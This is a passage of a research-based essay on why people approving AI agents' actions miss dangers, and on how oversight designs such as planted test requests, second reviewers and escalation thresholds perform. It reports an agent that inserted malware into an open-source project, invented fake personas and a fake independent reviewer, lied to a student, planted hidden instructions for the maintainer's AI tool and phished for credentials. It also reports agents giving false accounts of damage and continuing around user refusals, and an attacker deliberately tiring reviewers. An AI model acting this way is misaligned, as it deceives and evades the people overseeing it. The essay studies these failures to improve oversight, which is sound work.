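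Some of these approvals may have been genuine choices. A person who would like a lounge pass can reasonably approve one, even though the original task did not include it. Yan therefore distinguishes between what the task authorised and what the participant wanted. The 60% is based on what the task authorised, so it does not purely measure vigilance and probably understates how often these people would refuse something they clearly did not want.

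### Why fewer prompts did not make people stricter

Yan gave two other groups designs that asked them fewer questions. In the automated design, an AI model reviewed all 18 actions beforehand, allowed 8 and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the policy design, participants first set rules that the software then followed. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

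| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 60% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 54% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 40% |

If having fewer prompts made people more careful, they should have approved overreach less often in the second and third rows. In the second row, the model had removed eight harmless requests, and participants knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. The approval rate for overreach was about six points higher than in the first row, a difference small enough to be chance. The model referred every case of overreach to participants, who approved nearly half.

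One reason may be that people had little fatigue to relieve. Those in the first group spent about 142 seconds on their 18 decisions, roughly eight seconds each. Cutting eight prompts from a two-minute task is unlikely to have the same effect as cutting hundreds from a working day. People may also have judged each request on its merits, since whether someone wants travel insurance for $12 doesn't depend on how many other questions they have answered.

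The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to the moment of action. They then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were prompted about. Selection explains part of the difference from the other groups, because people who had chosen "never" for some kind of action saw no prompts for it, and those who did see prompts were more open to saying yes. But selection cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, 148 of the 245 overreach actions in this group (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group.

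Yan did not ask participants why they approved so much and does not claim to know. Choosing "ask" may itself have made approval more likely, since it already accepts that such an action is sometimes fine. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the task, and they approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that matched an earlier answer of "never". These are the study's clearest cases of people letting through something they had said they did not want, though some may have changed their minds when they saw the details. Participants in all three designs felt equally in control, so they could not have relied on that feeling to notice a problem.

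Yan's study has a single author and small groups. The margin of error around the first group's 60% would be about six points if its 238 decisions were independent, but it is wider because each person made seven of them. Participants were not risking their own money or messages. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later added people to the policy group alone to bring it closer to the size of the others. These later recruits did not create the gap, because among the 94 people initially assigned at random, the policy group blocked 25 points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. Yan registered the main outcomes and exclusion rules in advance. The comparison of approval rates was exploratory, and only the difference in blocking between the policy group and the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests.

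### Independent evidence

A third experiment falls between the other two. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which violated the user's instructions. Two thirds of the violations could be recognized only by considering earlier steps. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a harmless-sounding file that it has filled with raw invoice data. Volunteers refused 45% of the violations when an ordinary prompt briefly described the action, and 76% when the screen showed the fullest evidence. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from about 8% to about 14%.

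Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they had only 20 people for each kind of prompt. Neither they nor Yan repeated Anthropic's experiment, in which a single danger appears among many routine commands, so none of the studies here independently replicates the low figure. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted the general result when Anthropic published it, because he considers confirmation fatigue real. He also pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous actions through. He wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim, that the classifier protects against instructions that attackers plant in what an agent reads.

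In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Good reviewers of code are therefore not necessarily good reviewers of actions, and a company that chose people to approve agents' actions by the quality of their code review might gain little.

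Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*. About 48% thought they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. Around 77% believed they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%. If half of Anthropic's testers had read the dangerous command carefully and understood it, about half should have refused it. The testers may have been less careful than the surveyed practitioners, who were protecting their own work. People may also overestimate how carefully they read, or read a command without seeing what is wrong with it. Surveys can't distinguish between these explanations because respondents can't report dangers they didn't notice.

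### Why 13.6% and 60% can both be right

Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants faced different tasks, and several differences would make Yan's easier. Session length is the easiest to assess. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared. But even early in a session, the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous actions, so length can explain only a few percentage points of the gap of about 46.

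The wording probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday language, such as "Read your private messages", and hid the technical names behind an icon. Programmers usually see a command and must work out its effects themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, identified uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a request to run an installation script with a familiar name looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the refusal rate rose by 31 percentage points as the screen showed more of the relevant evidence. But even with their least informative prompt, people refused 45% of the time, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and the violations were often harder to see than those the testers faced.

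The frequency of dangerous requests probably explains much of the remaining difference between the studies. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 requests (39%) were overreach, and in the study by Hossain and colleagues the rate was 50%. A participant in either would soon learn that some requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A tester who had approved thirty harmless commands in a row had good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who rarely encounter violations may behave differently from their volunteers.

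Yan's automated design raised the base rate of dangerous actions among prompts from 39% to 70%, and people did not refuse more. When danger is already common, making it more common seems to change little. Vigilance could still fall steeply when the base rate drops to 2% or 0.1%, but none of these experiments varied the base rate over that range.

The two studies also gave people different jobs. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", so reviewing was the whole task. Anthropic's testers were there for a coding study, and each prompt interrupted something else. Programmers at work are in the same position as Anthropic's testers, and so are people who use a consumer agent to save time, even if its prompts are as plain as Yan's. The rate for these people is probably below 60%, but it could be far above 13.6%.

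Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur. Such studies are expensive because a realistic session can contain only one or two dangers, so each participant provides only one or two useful observations. Yan obtained seven per participant in about eleven minutes. With one planted danger per person, researchers would need about 530 people in each group to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 13.6% and 20%. Researchers running small independent studies therefore have a practical reason to make dangers common, which probably raises the catch rates they find.

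## Why do people approve without checking?

A reviewer who approves harmless requests all day is watching for something that seldom happens. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He and later researchers found several reasons why capable people miss rare events. A reviewer may also approve without checking because they lack the information to judge a request, or because they reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth the effort.

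### Attention that fades

In Mackworth's test, people watched a clock-like pointer that moved in steps and reported its rare double steps. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive throughout. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline. So people who miss signals late in a watch are probably not just being lazy.

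Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers grow more reluctant to report a doubtful signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague concluded that they get worse at telling signals from background. Klein and Feltmate emphasise another possibility, that people stop paying attention for parts of the watch. During those lapses, watchers would report neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two effects.

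Losing attention altogether seems the most likely of these problems at an approval gate. A permission prompt stops the work until someone answers, so a programmer can't overlook it as an airman could overlook a blip. But the programmer can approve requests without reading them, and would then approve dangerous and safe ones alike. Claude Code's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which fits this explanation. To confirm it, Anthropic would need to show that the testers also refused fewer safe commands as their sessions went on.

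### Dangers that hardly ever appear

The approval experiments left open what happens to a reviewer's catch rate when dangerous requests become very rare. Visual search studies have tested the effect of rarity on how often people miss a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect even in trained radiologists and American airport security officers.

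The decline can be much steeper for particular kinds of target. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches by people playing Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The game was not a controlled experiment, so the rarest items may also have been harder to see. If the pattern holds for approvals, a programmer who has seen several attempts at mass deletion may notice the next one but miss a command that leaks a password.

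People seem less likely to raise an alarm, whether correct or false, when the things they are looking for are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the target was a row with one slightly larger disk. The share of rows with a target ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms.

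Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. Wolfe's searchers found 70% of the targets that appeared 1% of the time, but they knew what they were looking for and had no other task.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

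The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of these (3%). Although the gauges or map contradicted the wrong instructions, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. Their advantage came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the 12 events where it was wrong and they needed to overrule it, they got about 5.6 right, compared with about 11.8 for the students without it. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good. In an approval pipeline,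 mistakes on the few dangerous requests usually do far more harm than that.

Excessive trust doesn't fully explain these results. The students thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour among pilots. In a simulated flight, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

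Skitka and her colleagues suggested several explanations. People take mental shortcuts, and they make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. They also tend to obey authority, which a computer can seem to have. The experiment could not show how much each of these contributed.

Doctors show a similar effect with current AI systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

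Doctors given only correct AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in half of the cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The effect on the flawed cases alone may have been larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a different study, of 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy below the unaided baseline. It also reports that people defer more as the machine's answer becomes harder to verify.

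### Starting from a proposed answer

A reviewer at an approval gate sees the agent's proposal before forming a view, and people in that position tend to end up close to what was proposed, which psychologists call anchoring. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists gives an idea of how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how the radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

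| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The study can't separate anchoring from trust in the supposed AI product, because it included no suggestions from a source the radiologists considered unreliable. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged both. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of sensible requests from an agent has seen a much longer run of good output than these radiologists did.

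Anchoring may be stronger at an approval gate than in radiology. A radiologist has a scale with several possible answers and an image to compare with the suggestion. A programmer who sees a command to delete certain branches only has to decide whether to run it, and can do that without working out which branches should be deleted.

### Losing the skill to judge

Judging a proposal also takes knowledge, and people may lose it when software does the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, which leaves the operator least prepared to step in at the most critical moments.

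A programmer can lose awareness of the code within an hour if an agent changes twenty files while they read email, but can usually recover it by reading the changes. Skill takes months or years to build and presumably fades slowly. A reviewer may not notice the loss, because noticing it takes some of the same skill. New workers may never acquire that skill. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

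Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's idea to agents and conclude that supervising them gradually wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Good oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the field. Prolonged use of automation weakens all three, and people who supervise agents all day use automation in this way.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. The paper cites studies of skill loss and reduced vigilance, interviews with developers who felt distant from the code they had to review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of this concerns people who hand work over to AI, and the paper reports no experiment of its own on people who review agents, so its conclusion is an inference. Approving commands all day could plausibly make someone a worse reviewer, but the cause might be that they no longer write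 the commands themselves, which would also be true if they did no reviewing. To test the claim directly, researchers could compare the catch rates of people who spend months approving an agent's actions with those of people who do the same amount of reviewing but still do some of the work by hand.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. The first is that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the person tries to keep track of a plan with many steps. The second is that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reason is stronger because it identifies a lasting difference between the two tasks. The second depends on how fast people learn, and Mitchell and colleagues offer little evidence about that.

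Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often use human approval as a signal when they train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. Drexler's persuasive adviser had a similar problem, because its developers rewarded it for what clients accepted. Nobody would have to intend the loop, but it depends on every step happening, including developers treating quick approvals as evidence of success. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not show that it has.

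### Prompts that leave out what matters

A rested, skilled and suspicious reviewer can still approve a dangerous action if the prompt does not reveal the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of its 290 reports of mishandled files partly to human review. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without individual approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The rest involved uninformative prompts, and a few had both problems.

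One example in the study is a programmer who approves "cargo build", an ordinary command for building a program written in Rust. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the build can read the programmer's private login key and change their command-line settings. The approval prompt looks the same either way, so reading it more carefully would not help, and a reviewer who refused every build could not get any work done.

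These reports don't show how often reviewers fail, because people post about accidents and rarely about the requests they refused in time. The study does show that two different problems can lead to a bad approval. Some reviewers have stopped reading the prompts and might be persuaded to start again. Others read "cargo build" and see nothing wrong, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help them.

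The shortage of information gets worse when several agents work together. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one agent may plan, another carry out the plan and a third evaluate the result, and that important information can be lost between them before a person sees the output. Suppose the first agent in a chain notices that a supplier changed its bank details last week. If each of the next three agents has an 80% chance of passing this on, the warning has only a 51% chance of reaching the human reviewer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Otherwise, the reviewer just sees a request to pay a familiar supplier the correct amount.

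The agents' own accounts may not fill the gap. In the file study, 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the damage describe it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% describe it giving a false account of events. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said he could not really see what an agent's helpers were doing or what instructions they had. Another refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals.

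### When skipping the check makes sense

Approving without checking can be a reasonable choice. Suppose that reading a request carefully takes 30 seconds of a programmer's time, worth $0.50, that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that careful reading catches half of the dangerous requests while a quick click catches none. Reading 10,000 requests then costs $5,000 and prevents, on average, half of one harmful action, so it is worth the money only if a harmful action would cost more than $10,000.

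In general, reading pays when

p × c × H > k,

where p is the base rate, c is the catch rate of a careful reader, H is the harm and k is the cost of reading one request. Whatever lowers p or c makes skipping more reasonable. A reader who catches only 5% of the dangers, perhaps because the prompts are uninformative, should read only if the harm exceeds $100,000. Good automated protection has the same effect. If a classifier removes 89% of the dangerous requests before the person sees them, the threshold rises from $10,000 to about $91,000, so a person who then stops reading may be responding sensibly to a safer system.

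One compromise is to read carefully only the requests that could do great harm. Most practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues believed they did something like this. But a person first has to judge at a glance which requests those are. They can spot the danger that way in a command to delete a database, but not in a build command that uses a malicious component.

People also have poor information about the numbers in the formula. A programmer who has approved 3,000 requests without any trouble can be fairly sure that dangerous requests are rarer than 1 in 1,000, since at that rate the chance of such a clean record would be only 5%. But the chance would be 74% if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, and 97% if it were 1 in 100,000. The programmer can hardly distinguish between these two lower rates from experience, although reading becomes worthwhile at $10,000 of harm for the first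 and $100,000 for the second. The record may also look clean only because the programmer hasn't noticed the damage yet.

Experience is also a poor guide to the size of the harm. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 dangerous actions cost $100 to repair, and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average is about $50,000, so under the original assumptions reading every request is worth the time. But a programmer who has had a few of these accidents will almost certainly have seen only the $100 kind, and will conclude that reading is a waste of time.

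### Harm that falls on other people

This calculation assumes that the reviewer bears the harm, but often someone else does. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records, the patients suffer most of the harm, while the employee who clicked "approve" may be embarrassed. The employee still has to do all the reading. If the reviewer bears or cares about only a share s of the harm, reading seems worthwhile to them only when s × p × c × H > k. The table uses a cost of $0.50 per request, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a catch rate of 50%.

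| Share of the harm that counts for the reviewer | Harm above which the reviewer has reason to read |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $100,000 |
| 1% | $1,000,000 |

Reading is worthwhile for the group as a whole once the harm exceeds $10,000. A reviewer who counts only 1% of the harm will skip worthwhile checks when the harm is between $10,000 and $1 million.

Punishment can increase the reviewer's share, but only up to a point. Suppose an employee who let a disaster through would lose a job worth $80,000 to them, but the company traces only one disaster in ten to the person who approved it. The expected loss is $8,000, which is below the $10,000 threshold. It is the same whether the disaster costs $1 million or $1 billion, because the employee can lose no more than the job. Personal incentives are therefore weakest, relative to the stakes, for the very large harms that make people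 want a human check.

Experiments suggest that incentives matter less than the formula implies. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards changed how people searched for rare targets, but that the targets' frequency had a stronger effect. Raising the penalty for a bad approval might therefore change people's attitudes more than their catch rate.

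### Habit, fatigue, deadlines and trust

A reviewer's long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent, according to Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others.

One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked similar, and after a while he stopped caring. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. An interviewee who read each request and decided manually called it exhausting, and another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. One who had a delivery due in three hours said, "I'm not going to read anything". He would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked.

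Trust also plays a part. About 32% of those surveyed watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 57% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. But 63% sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee said he trusted his tool, but that this didn't mean it did what it claimed. Many people evidently approve requests from agents they don't entirely believe, much as Skitka's students followed an aid they underrated.

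The survey can't establish how much each cause contributes. The respondents volunteered, often through professional contacts or social media, and they chose from answers the researchers had written after the interviews. People may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit that they never read prompts. Behavioural data could better separate these explanations. If trust is the main cause, people should become stricter after the agent makes a visible mistake. If it is fatigue, they should refuse more often after a break, and if it is deadlines, they should refuse less often just before a release. If it is habit, they should approve a familiar-looking prompt even when it comes from an agent they have never used.

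The distinction matters in practice because some permission systems use a person's past decisions to predict what they would allow next. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated clicks as a stable preference. A programmer who approves fifty similar requests on the evening before a deadline may have considered none of them, and a system that learns from those clicks would treat them as standing permission.

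## When do human checks work?

In July 2026, two people stopped an AI agent from putting malicious code into a real open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set the agent a hacking exercise and deliberately given it access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent proposed a change containing malware. It then invented other users to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, but the maintainer refused.

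Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was the first to notice the malware, according to a Reuters article republished by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He found it while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong, and Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a second opinion. According to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he also ran the code in an isolated environment, which confirmed his suspicion. The project's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons".

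Demir could recognise the danger but had to rely on the creator, who might not have noticed it alone, to reject the change. Reuters could not reach the creator, so nobody outside the project knows how closely the creator had read the code before Demir's warning.

Even so, the creator was in a much better position to check the change than a programmer clicking through an agent's prompts. The creator had not asked for the change and lost nothing by rejecting it, whereas a programmer who refuses a command holds up work they want done. The project was also the creator's own, and its users would have blamed the creator for an infection. Having written the program, the creator probably had a good idea of what a genuine fix would look like. The creator also had time to think, because the change would stay out of the project unless someone accepted it. AISI's timeline of the episode, reproduced in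 Willison (2026), runs to 34.5 hours.

These advantages affect every term in the earlier condition for when reading is worthwhile, p × c × H > k. Code from a stranger is more likely to be malicious than a routine command from one's own agent, so p is higher. A reviewer who can run the code has a higher catch rate c, and an owner counts more of the harm H. The reviewer also spends the effort k once rather than hundreds of times a day.

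Luck also played a part in catching the malware. Suppose that each person who reads a proposed change has a 10% chance of spotting malware. Five readers would spot it about 41% of the time and fifty readers more than 99% of the time, so a small project with few visitors has much weaker protection than a famous one. The agent also tried to get around the maintainer. According to SC World, it left hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding tool and sent malicious messages to obtain credentials that could have let it accept the change itself. The maintainer's refusal would not have blocked either route. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and rested on human vigilance.

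Most reports of foiled attacks are hard to interpret because successful attacks may go unnoticed. This one is more informative because AISI reviewed all 122 runs of its tests and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, but one refusal is not enough to estimate how often human checks catch attacks.

### Who has the last word

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI system, and worse where the AI system outperformed people.

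Approving an agent's action is a decision, so this result counts against approval gates where the software is the better judge. But the outcome also depends on how a pipeline combines the two judgements. If either the person or the software can block an action, adding the person can't reduce the share of dangerous actions blocked, though in Anthropic's experiment it would hardly have raised that share. Adding the person also causes more false alarms.

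If the person can overrule the software, the combination can be much worse than the software alone. If Anthropic's testers had had the final say over its classifier and judged the same way, the catch rate would have fallen from 89% to their own 13.6%. The real drop would presumably have been smaller, because a warning from the classifier would have made many of them more careful. A company that trusts its classifier more than its reviewers could still let the reviewers block actions but require a second person's agreement to lift a block.

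### Judging first and reviewing plans

A reviewer who records a decision before seeing the AI system's recommendation cannot anchor on that recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, an idea from earlier research on AI-assisted decisions. It also lets an auditor check later how often the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, which gives companies that sell AI systems a reason not to use pre-commitment.

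Pre-commitment, where a person records a judgment before seeing the AI's output, suits diagnosis better than approval. A radiologist can rate an image unaided, but a programmer who hasn't seen the agent's command has nothing to rate. The programmer could instead list the branches to be deleted, and ordinary software could compare that list with the branches the command would delete. If the programmer listed only branches on their own machine, a command that would delete the shared copies would fail the comparison, even if the programmer could not have spotted the problem by reading the command. This works for a task with a short, predictable result, but for a job with a hundred steps, writing down every expected result could take as long as doing the work.

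Reviewing a plan is less demanding than reviewing single commands, and users reject plans far more often. A plan shows whether the agent has understood the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. A plan can expose both kinds of mistake early. Only 34% of developers had stepped in because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, which a plan may not mention.

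A good plan can also make people too confident about what an agent will do next. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. But agents revise their plans when a tool fails or a file is missing, so the approved version may be out of date within minutes. A reviewer could ask to see the plan again whenever the agent departs from it, though this works only if the software or the agent detects the departure.

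### Planted errors and second readers

Airport security keeps screeners alert and tests them with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the item was not real. An organisation can likewise plant test requests among an agent's real ones, provided that approving a planted request does no damage.

Planted errors can identify a very poor reviewer quickly. A reviewer who catches 45% of dangerous requests would miss five planted ones in a row only about 5% of the time, so someone who does probably catches fewer than half. Telling a good reviewer from an excellent one takes many more planted errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, which would let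 the organisation use the test to restore attention as well as measure it.

Planting test requests that look dangerous also makes such requests more common, which may counteract the drop in attention that occurs when dangers are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and the organisation plants 1 in 100. The reviewer then sees about a hundred planted requests for every real danger. This gives them a reason to look, but they also learn what planted requests look like and may end up catching little else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

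In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram for the same purpose, and a discussion or a further reading settles disagreements. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of dangerous requests together catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if their mistakes are unrelated and either can block a request. If each also refuses 3% of safe requests, together they refuse about 5.9%. Under the same conditions, two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests would together catch only about 25%, so they would still miss most of them.

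In practice the two reviewers may well make related mistakes, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did, especially if both see the same uninformative prompt. A second reviewer helps most when they have different information or test in a different way.

Someone can also fake a second reader. The agent in AISI's test ran a second account that claimed to have reviewed the code independently, and timed its comment to look like a separate opinion. The project's creator could have counted two users in favour of the change and one against it, when the disagreement was between one agent and one person. A project can therefore treat reviews from strangers as independent only if somebody has checked who the strangers are.

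### Asking less often

If reviewers' attention runs out, a pipeline might be safer when it sends them fewer requests. Turan (2026) built a model to test this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most chosen to be hard to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a reviewer.

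Turan simulated the reviewer with an assumed formula and did not fit it to data on people. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first C requests, then its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further request until it reached 20%. The table gives the results for three values of C. Dangerous actions include both those that should be blocked and those that needed approval.

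| Requests handled before fatigue begins (C) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the pipeline was safer when the reviewer saw about two thirds of the actions than when they saw all of them. The model's structure explains why. In a queue of 100 requests with C = 25, removing the first request moves the other 99 up one place. Their chances of being caught rise by a total of 0.8, the difference between the reviewer's best catch rate (100%) and worst (20%). The removed request now runs unchecked, so its own chance of being caught falls from 100% to zero. If dangers are spread evenly through the queue, removing the request makes the pipeline safer when it is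 less than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the others. The software that decides what to escalate therefore needs only a modest ability to recognise harmless requests.

Anthropic measured catch rates of 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, by the same calculation, removing a request helps if it is less than about 70% as likely to be dangerous as the average request. But reducing prompts would not raise the catch rate above a fresh reviewer's 17%. Yan found no benefit from fewer prompts, though those sessions were probably too short to test this model.

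Turan's model also implies that an attacker could tire out a reviewer on purpose. Suppose an attacker adds 50 harmless actions before a malicious one, and the reviewer begins to tire after 25 requests (C = 25). If a cautious system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the malicious action is about the 45th request, 20 past that limit, and the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it. If a system sends only 26%, the reviewer sees about 13 harmless actions and is still fresh when the malicious one arrives. Against that system, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire.

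It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. People's attention may decline less steeply than the model assumes, or the decline may disappear after a break, which the model does not include. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's set counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so the exact percentages mean little outside that set. Turan presents the result as a reason to run a study with human reviewers.

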